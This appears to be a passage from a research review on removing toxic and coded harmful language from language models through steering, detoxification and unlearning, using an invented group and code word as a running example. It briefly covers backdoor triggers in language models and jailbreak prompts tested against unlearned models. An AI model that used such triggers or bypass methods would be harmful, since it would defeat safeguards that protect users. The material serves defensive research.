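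### Steering without deleting

Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, leave the original model untouched and add two smaller ones beside it. The expert has trained on harmless comments and the anti-expert on toxic ones. At each step, all three models score every possible next token, and the system combines the scores:

P = softmax(z + α(z⁺ − z⁻))

In this formula, z is the original model's list of scores, z⁺ is the expert's and z⁻ is the anti-expert's. Softmax turns the combined scores into probabilities. The formula multiplies each token's original probability by the ratio of the expert's probability to the anti-expert's, raised to the power α, and then rescales the results to add up to 1. If the expert gives a word a probability of 1% and the anti-expert gives it 4%, setting α to 2, as in the main experiments, divides the word's original probability by 16 before rescaling.

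On 10,000 harmless prompts, DExperts cut the chance that at least one of 25 continuations was toxic from 52% to about 13%. It does this by steering the original model's output with two other models. The original model is unchanged, so it can still produce the same toxic text when someone runs it alone.

Steering with an anti-expert, a small model trained on toxic text, is easy to update because the target is whatever the anti-expert has learned. Three minutes of training on about 650 toxic comments was enough to reduce toxicity substantially. But if neither the anti-expert nor the small model it is compared with has seen "thimble" used as an insult, the two will probably give similar probabilities to a hostile sentence about thimbles. The ratio of those probabilities will then be close to 1, and the steering will do almost nothing.

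### Who chose the target, and when

In all of these experiments, somebody had to decide what counted as harmful before training began. The table lists the sources of those decisions.

| Method | Where the target came from | Date of the source |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | Harmful answers in PKU-SafeRLHF | 2023 |
| Early version of RMU | Keywords, papers and code that the benchmark's creators chose | 2024 |
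| GPT-2 toxicity direction | Annotators' labels on Jigsaw's comments | 2017 |
| Directions at nine layers | Toxic sentences in ParaDetox and annotators' labels in TRuST | 2022 and 2026 |
| IF-Guide | Detoxify's scores on RealToxicityPrompts | 2020 |
| DExperts | Annotators' labels on another set of Jigsaw comments | 2021 or earlier |

A removal method's target can be much older than the method itself. Lee and colleagues used their probe, trained on Jigsaw's labels from 2017, to generate the toxic half of their training pairs for DPO. Yang and colleagues trained on the same pairs in 2024. Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues did so again in 2026 with REPO, so the new method's definition of toxicity comes from annotators who worked nine years earlier. REPO's output was then scored with Perspective, another Jigsaw product, so the target and the test may well miss some of the same toxic language.

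The rule for combining annotators' judgements matters too. Liu and colleagues counted a comment as toxic if at least half its annotators called it toxic, and as harmless only if none did. They left out the comments in between, so neither of the small models in DExperts would learn from a comment containing a dog whistle that only a few annotators recognised.

An old target may still catch some new language. A direction from 2017 may pick up "thimbles are vermin" if the model represents it much as it represents older insults. To catch "Three more thimbles moved into our street", a developer would probably need new examples or labels from people who know the code.

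## How detoxified models perform on implicit and coded harm

Researchers have mostly tested detoxified models on explicit harm, as Coalson and colleagues point out. A few papers from 2025 and 2026 also test implicit harm, and their detoxified models usually scored better than the untreated ones. The size of the improvement depends on which classifier graded the text, and in some cases the same classifier had helped choose what to remove.

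### The same text under two classifiers

Coalson and colleagues scored the same continuations from their IF-Guide models with two classifiers, first Detoxify, which they say was trained mostly on explicit examples, and then ToxiGen-RoBERTa, which specialises in implicit toxicity. The table compares the two sets of scores for the billion-weight model, Pythia-1B, again calculated from the most toxic of each prompt's 25 continuations. RAD (reward-augmented decoding) is a steering method in which a second model scores the likely next words.

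| Treatment | Detoxify score | Reduction | ToxiGen-RoBERTa score | Reduction |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 0.585 | | 0.548 | |
| Word filter | 0.458 | 22% | 0.450 | 18% |
| Classifier filter | 0.375 | 36% | 0.404 | 26% |
| DPO | 0.437 | 25% | 0.401 | 27% |
| RAD | 0.162 | 72% | 0.286 | 48% |
| IF-Guide | 0.118 | 80% | 0.245 | 55% |

IF-Guide did best with both classifiers, but its advantage was smaller with ToxiGen-RoBERTa. The classifier filter also did worse with that classifier. Both methods had used Detoxify to choose what to remove. DPO had not, and it reduced toxicity by about the same amount with both classifiers.

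That pattern suggests a method looks best when the classifier used to choose its target also measures its results. But RAD didn't use Detoxify, and its reduction still shrank from 72% to 48%. RAD's scoring model may have been trained on comments similar to those used to train Detoxify. Alternatively, ToxiGen-RoBERTa may give fairly high scores to some harmless text, which would matter a lot when only the highest of 25 scores counts. When Coalson and colleagues combined IF-Guide with RAD, the Detoxify score fell to 0.038 but the ToxiGen-RoBERTa score fell only to 0.185.

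They also counted the prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations scored 0.5 or more. For the IF-Guide model, this was 6.5% of prompts with Detoxify and 23.0% with ToxiGen-RoBERTa. So for at least 16.5% of prompts, ToxiGen-RoBERTa flagged one or more continuations and Detoxify flagged none. The flagged continuations could be implicit harm that Detoxify missed or false alarms by ToxiGen-RoBERTa. The paper has no human ratings to show which they are.

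The fall from 0.548 to 0.245 is also an imperfect measure of implicit harm, because the prompts came from RealToxicityPrompts, which includes many openly toxic openings, and ToxiGen-RoBERTa presumably flags open insults too. BOLD, a set of prompts for studying demographic bias, is more relevant to implicit harm. On BOLD, the untreated model's ToxiGen-RoBERTa score was only 0.171. IF-Guide reduced this to 0.063, but DPO and RAD reduced it further, to 0.055 and 0.044. Coalson and colleagues suggest that DPO did well because its training pairs came from Wikipedia, as BOLD's prompts do.

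### Less toxic and less fluent

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDetox*, adjusted attention heads, the components that control how much each earlier token influences the current one. They estimated which heads contribute most to toxic text, then shifted the output of those heads towards its usual values for harmless text. In most experiments, they did this while the model was generating text, without changing its weights.

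The test sets called ToxiGen and Implicit Hate are paraphrased versions of the original datasets. Vicuna-13B, an older chat model, paraphrased each sentence twice, once politely and once with an instruction to make it toxic. That instruction may well have turned insinuations into open insults, so it is unclear how much of the material is still implicit. Detoxify graded the results.

With the paper's main settings, toxicity fell in all four models, each with 7 to 8 billion weights. It fell by 22–40% on the ToxiGen paraphrases and 18–49% on the Implicit Hate ones, compared with 10–23% on ParaDetox, where the toxic sentences are much more overt. However, these toxicity scores come from Detoxify, which is not good at detecting implicit harm, so they are weak evidence that the models' implicit harm fell.

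Wang and colleagues also varied the number of heads and the strength of the shift. The table shows the results for Llama-3-8B on the Implicit Hate paraphrases. GPT-4o-mini rated fluency from 0 (incoherent) to 2 (fluent). Lower perplexity is better.

| Heads shifted | Strength | Toxicity | Perplexity | Fluency |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | | 0.299 | 16.4 | 1.40 |
| 36 (main setting) | 5 | 0.214 | 17.0 | 1.28 |
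| 72 | 5 | 0.145 | 17.2 | 1.22 |
| 36 | 10 | 0.124 | 38.5 | 0.57 |
| 72 | 10 | 0.099 | 78.0 | 0.31 |

The strongest setting reduced toxicity by two-thirds but left the model barely able to write coherent text. Ranking by toxicity alone would put this model first, because gibberish about the Velmari isn't insulting. Shifting 72 heads at the lower strength worked much better, halving toxicity with little loss of fluency.

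Two of the paper's authors also rated Llama's output for 60 prompts, without knowing which version had produced each text. They judged 24.0% of the untreated model's texts toxic, compared with 18.4% for the main setting, a difference of three or four texts. Neither percentage matches a whole number of ratings out of 120, so some ratings may be missing. The ratings combine all three datasets, so they can't show what happened to implicit harm alone.

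There is better evidence that the shift works across datasets. When Wang and colleagues calculated the shift from ToxiGen paraphrases and applied it to those from Implicit Hate, Llama scored 0.216, almost the same as the 0.214 it got with a shift calculated from Implicit Hate. The ToxiGen shift worked on ParaDetox too. So the toxicity that Detoxify detects seems to have something in common across these datasets.

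Fine-tuning had a smaller effect than steering. Fine-tuning 18 heads without steering reduced Llama's score on the ToxiGen paraphrases from 0.250 to 0.220. Steering 36 heads without fine-tuning reduced it from 0.250 to 0.183.

### A category left out of the removal

A harder test is whether removal also reduces hostility towards a group that the removal target never mentioned. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026) came close to running this test in *Detoxification for LLM*. They had a language model rewrite hateful texts to be harmless while a small model trained on hateful text steered it away from toxic words. For each text, they kept the version that best combined a low Detoxify score with a meaning close to the original. They then fine-tuned four other models on these versions.

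The texts concerned gender, sexual orientation, race and religion. The ToxiGen test prompts also covered physical and mental disability. *UniDetox* (2025) had used the same split. The table gives the share of prompts for which Detoxify scored at least one of 25 continuations above 0.5.

| Model | Covered categories, untreated | Covered categories, treated | Disability, untreated | Disability, treated |
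|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT2-XL | 54% | 18% | 40% | 19% |
| Llama-2-7B | 59% | 16% | 55% | 18% |
| OPT-6.7B | 79% | 16% | 84% | 19% |
| Falcon-7B | 59% | 13% | 56% | 15% |

The treatment worked nearly as well on disability, which it did not cover, as on the categories it targeted, except in GPT2-XL, where the reduction was 53% rather than 67%. This is the best sign in these papers that removing harmful language can also work on categories outside the target.

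However, the models may just have become blander. The variety of two-word sequences in GPT2-XL's output fell by about half, and Shao and colleagues acknowledge that strong detoxification can make a model's writing more cautious and formulaic. A model that produces stock phrases on every subject will write fewer insults about disabled people, even if it represents disabled people the same way as before.

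Optimising for Detoxify probably doesn't explain most of the improvement, even though Detoxify both helped to choose the training texts and graded the results. When Shao and colleagues tried a simpler version of the method on GPT2-XL, the figure for the covered categories was 28% with the selection step and 26% without it. Detoxify could still have missed implicit harm in the output of every version.

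### The DExperts replication

In *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models*, Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar (2026) repeated the DExperts experiment, in which two small models steer a third away from toxic words. On RealToxicityPrompts, 95.8% of the untreated model's continuations scored below 0.5 for toxicity, and DExperts raised that to 100%. On ToxiGen prompts, 98.5% of continuations with DExperts scored below 0.5. The researchers call the drop from 100% to 98.5% a "robustness gap" between explicit and implicit harm.

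A gap of 1.5 percentage points is weak evidence for that. The untreated model wasn't run on ToxiGen, so the effect of DExperts there is unknown. If 10% of the untreated model's continuations would have scored as toxic, DExperts prevented most of them, but if only 1.5% would have, it prevented none.

The paper also gives no sample sizes. If each test used 200 texts, the gap would be three texts and could easily be due to chance, but with 2,000 it would be 30 texts and almost certainly real. The ToxiGen continuations could also run to 30 tokens instead of 20, which gave the model more room to write something toxic. The extra length probably also explains why DExperts took 3.2 seconds per text on ToxiGen, up from 2.0, since generating 50% more tokens would take about 3.0 seconds on any prompts. Surana and colleagues suggest instead that it was working harder on difficult prompts.

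The biggest problem is the use of Perspective to grade the texts, because it gives low scores to dog whistles and often misses implicit hate. Surana and colleagues list this among their limitations. The 98.5% of texts that passed could still include a lot of contempt expressed in polite language. The result also isn't a good guide to current systems, because the model was the smallest GPT-2, with 117 million weights. The experiment doesn't establish a gap between explicit and implicit harm, or show that any gap is small.

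### When one classifier sets the target and grades the result

Suppose an untreated model writes 1,000 texts about the Velmari, of which 100 contain explicit harm and another 100 contain implicit harm. A toxicity classifier flags 90 of the explicit texts and 20 of the implicit ones, with no false alarms. A developer uses this classifier to choose what to remove, and the treatment removes nine-tenths of the harm the classifier flags but none of the harm it misses.

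| Texts out of 1,000 | Untreated | Treated |
|---|---:|---:|
| Explicit harm, flagged | 90 | 9 |
| Explicit harm, missed | 10 | 10 |
| Implicit harm, flagged | 20 | 2 |
| Implicit harm, missed | 80 | 80 |
| All flagged texts | 110 | 11 |
| All harmful texts | 200 | 101 |

Harm has fallen by about half overall, and implicit harm by only 18%, but a developer who grades the result with the same classifier would measure a 90% drop in harm.

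In general, the true reduction is

R = v × r + (1 − v) × s

where v is the share of the original harm that the classifier flags, r is the reduction in that harm, and s is the reduction in the harm it misses. In the example, v is 0.55, r is 0.9 and s is 0, so R is 0.495. The classifier measures only r. If the treatment also removed half the harm that the classifier misses, R would rise to 0.72. If the model instead replaced some of its slurs with insinuations, s would be negative and R would be lower than 0.495. The classifier would report 90% in every case.

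A second classifier can help even if it isn't very accurate. Suppose it detects 70% of harmful texts, and its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. It would flag 140 texts before the treatment and about 71 afterwards, so its counts would correctly show that harm had fallen by about half. A more accurate classifier that missed the same texts as the first would be less useful. This is why ToxiGen-RoBERTa's scores are valuable in the IF-Guide experiment, even if it is inaccurate.

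False alarms can also make a treatment look better than it is. The audit by Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues found that commercial moderation services flag many harmless texts about minorities. If a treated model stops mentioning the Velmari, a classifier like these will detect less toxicity, but part of the drop will come from the loss of harmless mentions.

REPO, the method that tries to erase the internal difference between toxic and harmless text, has no results on implicit harm. Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues tested it on RealToxicityPrompts and on continuations like those it had trained on, and graded it only with Perspective. They say they chose Perspective so their results could be compared with earlier work, and that REPO never trains against Perspective's scores. They also argue that changes inside the model are stronger evidence than any classifier's score.

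The argument has some merit, because those changes show that REPO did more than suppress a few words at the output. But the REPO researchers found the relevant neurons using a toxicity direction learned with a probe, as Lee and colleagues did. A probe trained on openly toxic comments finds the neurons that respond to open toxicity. The internal evidence may therefore miss the same implicit harm that Perspective misses.

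### Old insults and new terms

None of these experiments tested a term that people coined after the model was detoxified. RealToxicityPrompts dates from 2020, the Implicit Hate Corpus from 2021 and ToxiGen from 2022, whereas IF-Guide, CausalDetox and Shao and colleagues' method date from 2025 and 2026. DExperts is slightly older than ToxiGen, but ToxiGen mostly tests familiar stereotypes, not new terms.

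Shao and colleagues' removal target did not include insults about disability, but these insults are far older than the models, which had probably learned them in pre-training. The treatment only had to make the models less likely to produce them. A new insult such as "thimble" reaches the model only after treatment, either in a prompt or in another round of training. Even if treatment removed much of the contempt for the Velmari that a model had learned earlier, the model might still learn the new word from a few hundred posts.

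A good result on existing implicit harm is therefore evidence that detoxification covers the kinds of harm tested. It also makes it more plausible that detoxification will work on some new terms, but doesn't measure whether it does.

### An experiment on terms coined after removal

A clean first experiment could use invented groups and code words, so that researchers control exactly when a model learns each term. They could take an open model, choose 40 ordinary words such as "thimble", and randomly assign 20 to be old terms and 20 to be new ones. Half the new terms would refer to groups that the old terms also insult, and half to groups that the removal target never mentions. This would show whether removal carries over to a new word for the same group, to a new group, or to neither.

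The researchers would first train the model on posts that use the old terms, both as insults and in their ordinary senses. They would then make three copies. The first would undergo removal with a target based only on the old terms. The second would get the same amount of extra training on harmless text, to show the effect of extra training alone. The third would undergo the same removal as the first, then a second removal once the new terms had appeared, to show how much the method can achieve with an up-to-date target.

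Next, the researchers would introduce the new terms to all three copies. In one version of the test, the prompt would include a few example posts. In another, the researchers would train every copy on the same new posts and test it after 10, 100 and 1,000 of them. After a removal method is applied, a model might still learn a new insult but take longer to do so, and a single test at the end would miss the delay.

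The posts should also introduce some friendly or neutral nicknames. If the treated copy is slow to learn those too, it has become worse at learning words in general, and its failure to pick up insults doesn't show that the removal worked.

The main measure would be how often each copy uses a new term as an insult when it continues a neutral opening. People who have learned the code should judge this without knowing which copy produced the text. They should also count insults that use no code word, in case the same contempt appears in other words. Toxicity classifiers could also grade the texts, but only for comparison, and they should include at least one that did not help choose the target.

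Let S be the share of insulting continuations from the copy with harmless extra training, and F the share from the copy whose target covered only the old terms. The carry-over from old terms to new ones is then

C = (1 − F_new / S_new) / (1 − F_old / S_old)

Suppose removal reduces insulting uses of the old terms from 40% to 4%, a 90% fall, and insulting uses of the new terms from 30% to 24%, a 20% fall. C is then 20/90, or 0.22, so the percentage reduction for the new terms is less than a quarter of that for the old ones. A value near 1 would mean that an old target still works well, while a value near 0 would mean that developers must update the target for each new term.

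The number of terms matters more than the number of texts, because a model's continuations for a single term tend to resemble one another. If the effect of removal varies between terms with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, 20 new terms would give a 95% confidence interval of about 7 points on either side of the average. With 80 terms, the interval would be a little over 3 points on either side.

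The researchers would also need to check whether the model had lost other abilities. Each copy should still write sensibly about sewing, answer factual questions about the invented groups, and explain why a hostile post is insulting. That last ability needs its own test, because recognising an insult and producing one are different tasks. For example, *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (2026) reports that a treated version of Llama-3.2-3B became better at identifying toxic tweets in the Implicit Hate Corpus, but that result doesn't show whether the model writes less implicit hate.

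Invented groups have a serious drawback, because a model has no stereotypes about the Velmari from pre-training but has seen a great deal of prejudice against real minorities. A new insult for a real group might be easier to learn because it fits what the model already associates with that group. A second experiment should use real coded terms that journalists or researchers exposed after an open model's training ended, with a removal target built only from earlier material. Kim, Jeon and Lee compared dates in a similar way for ordinary new words in Korean. Since coded terms circulate before anyone exposes them, the researchers would also have to search the model's training data for each term and exclude any whose coded use was already there.

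## Why forgetting one wording can leave others intact

Nobody seems to have run that experiment on newly coined insults, but researchers have run a similar one on facts. Because a fact has a right answer, they can make a model unlearn it in one wording and then measure how readily the model still gives that answer in another. Ye, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent*, found that unlearning worked much better on the kind of wording used in training than on other kinds, a tendency called form dependence.

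### Four ways to ask for the same fact

The ORT benchmark covers 200 well-known people, including the novelist Stephen King, and uses four question formats. In the first, the model answers a direct question, and in the second, it fills in a blank. The third covers the same facts as the second, but the questions are multiple choice and the model answers with the letter of an option. In the fourth, the model answers a direct question by spelling out the answer one character at a time, which forces it to use different tokens.

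Ye and colleagues tried four methods on Llama-3-8B. Refusal training and DPO trained the model on questions. Refusal training taught it to give replies such as "I don't know", and DPO also penalised the original answer. Gradient ascent and NPO trained the model on ordinary text about each person. The table shows how far the probability of the right answer fell. The figures in brackets show the fall for facts the model was meant to keep.

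| Method | Direct question | Fill-in-the-blank | Multiple choice | Spelled-out answer |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Refusal training | 58% (48%) | 34% (29%) | 6% (5%) | 19% (14%) |
| DPO | 49% (33%) | 27% (20%) | 4% (1%) | 12% (6%) |
| Gradient ascent | 42% (8%) | 49% (21%) | 20% (8%) | 15% (4%) |
| NPO | 47% (6%) | 53% (21%) | 20% (7%) | 17% (5%) |

Refusal training worked best on direct questions, which look most like its training examples, and barely worked on multiple choice. The figures in brackets suggest that even where the training seemed to succeed, it hadn't removed the facts. The model had mostly learned to refuse questions, no matter who they were about.

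Gradient ascent and NPO were more selective. They did about as well on fill-in-the-blank questions as on direct ones, but much worse when the answer required tokens that were not in the training text.

The multiple-choice results slightly understate how well gradient ascent worked, because guessing alone gets some answers right. If each question had four options, guessing would be right 25% of the time, so even perfect forgetting could lower the probability only from 71% to 25%, a reduction of about 65%. Gradient ascent would then have achieved about a third of the possible reduction. The spelled-out answers don't have this problem, and gradient ascent's effect on them was also about a third of its effect on the direct questions.

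Results on a second model, Mistral-7B, were less clear. Gradient ascent lowered the probability of spelled-out answers by 55% for facts the model was meant to forget, but also by 42% for facts it was meant to keep, so the model had mainly become worse at spelling out answers. On multiple choice, the reduction was only 3%.

### What happens to the association

The loss functions of gradient ascent and NPO depend only on the probabilities of the tokens in the forget set. If a text says that King was born in 1947, training makes "1947" less likely in text about King. But the answer to a multiple-choice question might be "A", which the training did not make less likely. If the weights still connect King with 1947, the model can choose the right option.

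Ye and colleagues inferred this explanation from the models' answers and did not observe it inside the model. But it fits the earlier finding that DPO leaves a model's ability to produce toxic text largely in place.

Suppose a developer applies gradient ascent to several hundred hostile posts about "thimbles". The model becomes less likely to write "thimbles" in posts like these. If the Velmari's enemies then switch to another tailoring word, training won't have lowered that word's probability, just as it didn't lower the probability of the letter "A". A prompt that shows the new word in use might be enough to connect it with whatever the model still associates with the Velmari.

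Gradient ascent also makes the other words in the posts less likely in similar contexts. This might make the new word somewhat less likely too, but it might also affect harmless posts about people moving into a street.

### Other questions, scripts and inferences

Later work found the same pattern with scientific claims. Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026), in *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, wrote up to eight questions about each claim and divided the questions by type into two sets. They trained OLMo-3-7B, an open model, to forget the answers to one set of computer science questions by combining gradient ascent with ordinary training on a retain set. Its accuracy fell from 94% to 58% on that set, but only from 89% to 88% on the other.

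In one exception, applying NPO with a retain loss to Llama-3-8B lowered accuracy on medical claims from 72% to 27% on the trained set and from 56% to 15% on the other. But the model's score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, also fell from 65% to 47%. Its accuracy on the retain questions went up, so a developer who checked only those would have missed this drop.

An even smaller change, from one script to another, can be enough. Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning*, made a model unlearn a fact about an invented author using a Hindi question written in Latin letters. The probability of the right answer fell from 54% to less than 0.1%. For the same question in the usual Hindi script, it fell only from 98% to 96%. This is the closest of these results to algospeak, and it suggests that removing one spelling of an insult may leave another untouched.

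Skow and colleagues also made models unlearn facts in one language and tested for those facts in others. RMU, which scrambles internal representations, removed at least 90% of the model's gained access to the facts in only 18% of the other languages. Gradient ascent plus a retain loss did so in 71%, but it often made the right answer less likely than in a model that had never learned the facts. How much unlearning depends on the form of the text therefore varies a lot between methods.

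*Erasing Without Remembering* (Wang, Jing and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model that forgets a fact also forgets what the fact implies. Its benchmark, UGBench, compares 13 unlearning methods on rephrased questions, reversed questions, other names for the same person, and questions that need one extra step of reasoning. For example, a model that has forgotten who Prince Charles's son is should also be unable to give the son's birthday.

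They blame poor results on two things: the right answer re-emerges in the model's middle layers, and paraphrases of it stay fairly likely. Their own method, PerMU, tries to address both. It adds random noise to the numbers that represent the subject's name, so that the model no longer recognises the subject and falls back on grammar and context. The training target is then

p_target = p(y | x′) − C × p(y | x)

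where x is the original question, x′ is the version with noise, and C is 0.1 in the main experiments. Subtracting the normal predictions lowers the right answer and its close relatives further. The developer trains the model to make these altered predictions when it reads the original question.

After Llama-2-7B unlearned 5% of a set of invented authors, the probability of the right answer to a rephrased question was 30% with PerMU and 53–71% with the other methods. For a model that had never learned about those authors, it was 12%. PerMU did much worse on questions that needed a further step, where the right answer still had a probability of 70%, compared with 19% for a model that had never learned the facts. Two of the older methods did slightly better, at 68%.

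However, UGBench is weaker evidence of form dependence than it seems, because most of the older methods hadn't forgotten the original wording either. After gradient ascent, the right answer still had a probability of 83% on the questions used in training and 60% on the rephrased ones. Such results can't show that successful forgetting failed to spread to other wordings. Neither can the answers that re-emerged in the middle layers, because the model still ranked them highly in its final layers.

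PerMU would also be awkward to use on coded terms, because adding noise to "thimbles" might make the model forget the sewing tool, and adding it to "Velmari" might remove harmless facts about the Velmari.

### More varied examples

What a model learns can also depend on the form of its training examples. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026), a model that had read facts only as statements could reproduce none of them when the request took the form of a list. When 5% of the facts in its training also appeared in request forms, it could reproduce 38% of a separate group of facts that it had read only as statements. With 20%, it could reproduce 74%. Paraphrasing the statements made almost no difference.

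The same seems to be true of unlearning. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (Peleg, Singh and colleagues, 2026) introduces SUITE, a dataset covering 25 facts about each of four topics, including the 1986 Challenger space shuttle disaster. Its training questions ask for each fact directly and in reverse, in many wordings. Its test questions use new wordings, and some are indirect and never name the topic. A fact counts as forgotten only if no question brings it out.

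NPO left 96% of the Challenger facts recoverable after training on a narrower set that had only direct questions to forget, and 12% after training on SUITE. Much of that improvement came from reversed questions, which SUITE includes in training, so not all of it is transfer to new kinds of question. The indirect questions are a better test of transfer because no model trained on them. After narrow training, they drew out three facts that NPO had hidden from direct questions, and after training on SUITE they drew out one. SUITE also has a more varied retain set, so it's harder to tell which change helped. With RMU, every fact was still recoverable.

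Peleg and colleagues got better results with their own method, JensUn++, which trains the model to refuse even after it has begun to give the forbidden answer. After Llama-3.2-3B unlearned all four topics in turn, only 3% of the facts were recoverable, down from 95%. Asking in other languages or trying to trick the model recovered no more facts. This is strong evidence that unlearning doesn't have to depend on the form of the question, at least when developers know exactly which facts to remove.

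The same experiments show how easily removal can target a word instead of its meaning. After narrow training, RMU disrupted answers whenever "Challenger" appeared with a capital letter, but not when it appeared in lowercase. Models trained with most of the other methods also failed a question about the letters in the word. A developer who removed "thimble" would need sewing questions in the retain set to prevent this.

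### When forgetting spreads

In some experiments, unlearning has spread to content that was never in the forget set. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *From Theft to Bomb-Making*, trained models to unlearn harmful answers to 100 requests, refuse those requests and keep answering ordinary questions. They tested the models on 100 different harmful requests, using several known ways of getting around safeguards. With a set of ten hand-written prompts, the requests succeeded 68% of the time on Llama-3.1-8B without this training, 54% after refusal training alone, and less than 1% after unlearning.

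Unlearning some harmful answers makes others less likely, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to similarities among the answers. Different instructions for crimes often share steps and stock phrases, and the model represents them similarly. After unlearning, the model still gave useful answers to 97% of harmless questions on related subjects, but it refused 30% of a set of harmless requests that looked dangerous, compared with 4% before. *JPU* (2026) later found that models can still have routes to the harmful content after unlearning.

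The limits that Zhang and colleagues found matter more for hateful language. Unlearning worked less well on requests such as one for an article calling disabled people a burden on the economy. Instructions for making a weapon tend to resemble each other, but a writer can argue for contempt in many ways. In another test of 15 requests in each of 16 categories, most failures involving hate or discrimination were subtle or implicit. For example, the model gave biased results when asked to sort people's profiles by nationality.

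*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) offers a closer parallel to coded terms. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a model produces when it reads a particular trigger. The researchers studied six models with eight triggers, each made of three unusual words. One trigger made the model switch to French, for instance, and another made it write in capitals. The researchers then trained the models to ignore one trigger at a time.

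In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the German trigger also disabled the French one, as did removing either of the triggers that controlled capital letters. Extra training on ordinary text did not disable it. Two triggers that produced a fixed sentence mostly kept working when the others were removed. Removing one trigger disabled another when it changed the model's internal activity in nearly the same way as removing the other directly would have. Below a certain degree of similarity, the other trigger kept working.

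A coded term is a bit like a trigger, because people who know the code respond to it differently from people who don't. If a model handles several coded insults in similar ways, removing one might weaken the rest. But each of the eight triggers was three odd words dropped into ordinary text, and Bouger and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have just learned to ignore that pattern. "Thimble", by contrast, is a common word that fits naturally into a sentence. The models had also learned all the triggers before the removal began, so the experiment doesn't show what happens to a term that a model learns afterwards.

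### From facts to contempt

Part of a coded term's meaning is much like a fact. "Who are the thimbles?" has a definite answer, and the experiments on facts suggest that a developer could remove that answer from the model fairly thoroughly by using varied examples. The model then couldn't explain the insult to someone who asked. A new coded term would have a new definition, which the old examples wouldn't cover.

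Contempt should be harder to remove than a fact because it isn't tied to one definite answer. A forget set can cover many ways of asking when Stephen King was born, but not every way of implying that the Velmari are thieves. But insults often share words, tone and stereotypes, while most facts have little to do with one another, and this should help removal spread from one insult to another. Shao and colleagues' treatment, for example, also reduced toxic text about disability, which it had not targeted.

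Which effect is stronger probably depends on the kind of harm. Explicit insults share many surface features, so the effect of removing some of them may well spread further than the effect of removing facts. Implicit remarks have less in common, and the features they share often appear in harmless text too, so the experiments on facts probably overestimate how well removal would work for them. The evidence for this is limited, because the direct comparison used only 15 requests per category and one model, and none of these experiments tested coded insults.

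Failures to remove contempt are also harder to notice than failures to remove a fact, because researchers can easily check whether a model still says "1947" but may overlook a new insinuation.

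## Broader removal targets and what they take away

A developer cannot list every way of implying that the Velmari are thieves. Two methods are meant to avoid the need for such a list. One changes how a model represents a single concept, regardless of the surrounding wording. The other starts from a list of what the model should keep and removes everything else. But broader targets tend to remove more harmless language along with the harmful.

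### Replacing one concept with another

Ye and colleagues proposed rank-one concept redirection as a remedy for form dependence. People can word a question about Stephen King in many ways, but the model has to identify King to answer any version. The researchers therefore edited the weights so that the model would identify King as someone else, Donald Trump in their main example.

The method builds on research suggesting that a model's early layers gather much of its information about a person at the last token of the person's name. Part of each layer multiplies a pattern of activity by a matrix of weights, W, and adds the result to the token's internal representation. The edit changes W in only one layer.

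To make the edit, the developer runs five sentences containing "Stephen King" through the model and averages the patterns of activity at the last token of the name. Call this average k. The developer then averages the internal representations of "Donald Trump" in the same way and subtracts King's. The difference, R, is the shift that would turn King into Trump. The last step is to add this matrix to W:

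Δ = R kᵀP / (1 + kᵀPk)

The matrix P protects other knowledge by cancelling any part of the edit that would affect ordinary text, which Ye and colleagues represented with 100,000 Wikipedia entries. When the edited model processes King's name, the layer adds most of R, and later layers retrieve facts about Trump.

On Llama-3-8B, the probability of the right answer fell by 71% on direct questions, 60% on fill-in-the-blank questions, 25% on multiple choice and 29% when the model had to spell the answer out. All four drops were larger than those from the older methods that Ye and colleagues tested, and the facts the model was meant to keep became only 2–8% less likely. But the effect still depended on how the question was asked, and the edited model still gave the correct multiple-choice letter with a probability of 54%.

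An edit took 21 seconds, not counting a calculation that the developer does once for each model, while DPO took up to 40 minutes. The choice of replacement mattered little. Famous people worked best, but "Minecraft", "avocado" and even random noise also worked.

The edited model confidently gives false answers. When asked for King's first novel, it named *The Art of the Deal*. If a developer redirected "Velmari" to another group, the model might insult that group instead, and its history of the Velmari would be wrong.

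Redirecting "thimble" looks more promising, but the word's innocent sense gets in the way. Suppose the layer's pattern for "thimble" in a sewing manual is k′. The edit shifts the model's representation there by

R × kᵀPk′ / (1 + kᵀPk)

If kᵀPk is 9, the hostile use moves 90% of the way to the replacement. Because the two patterns are similar, kᵀPk′ might be 8, and the sewing use would then move 80% of the way. The developer could add sewing sentences to the protected text, but P would then cancel most of what the two uses share and leave little of the edit.

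Models of this kind read from left to right, which makes the problem worse. In "Three more thimbles moved into our street", the model's representation of "thimbles" can draw only on "Three more" and whatever came before. A sewing instruction can also begin with "Three more thimbles". If nothing precedes those words in either text, the two representations of "thimbles" are identical, and no edit at that word can separate the insult from the tool.

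Ye and colleagues tested only people's names, so nobody knows how well redirection works on ambiguous words. It should work better on a coined insult such as "cuckservative", which has no innocent meaning to lose. It is poorly suited to removing contempt in general, which has no single name to redirect. Atil and colleagues also found that toxicity is spread across many layers, whereas redirection edits only one.

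### Listing only what to keep

Sasaki, Nakayama and colleagues (2026), in *Exclusive Unlearning*, dispensed with the forget set altogether. The developer supplies a retain set, and the model writes the texts to forget by making up 40,000 varied requests and replies. Training then minimises

L = λ × (average of log π(x) over the model's own texts) + (1 − λ) × (average of −log π(x) over the retain set)

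Here π(x) is the probability the model gives to a text, and λ sets the balance between forgetting and keeping. Unlike the loss in gradient ascent, the first term has a minimum, which it reaches when the model gives every possible next token the same probability. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each would have a probability of 0.001%, and the model would write gibberish. A separate check detects when the model's predictions are nearly uniform and replaces the gibberish with a fixed refusal.

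Sasaki and colleagues tried this on four open models with 1 to 7 billion weights, using medical instructions and answers as the retain set. They compared it with ordinary unlearning, which combined gradient ascent on 40,000 harmful examples with training on the same medical data. They also tested DPO, a form of preference training, on 40,000 pairs of answers.

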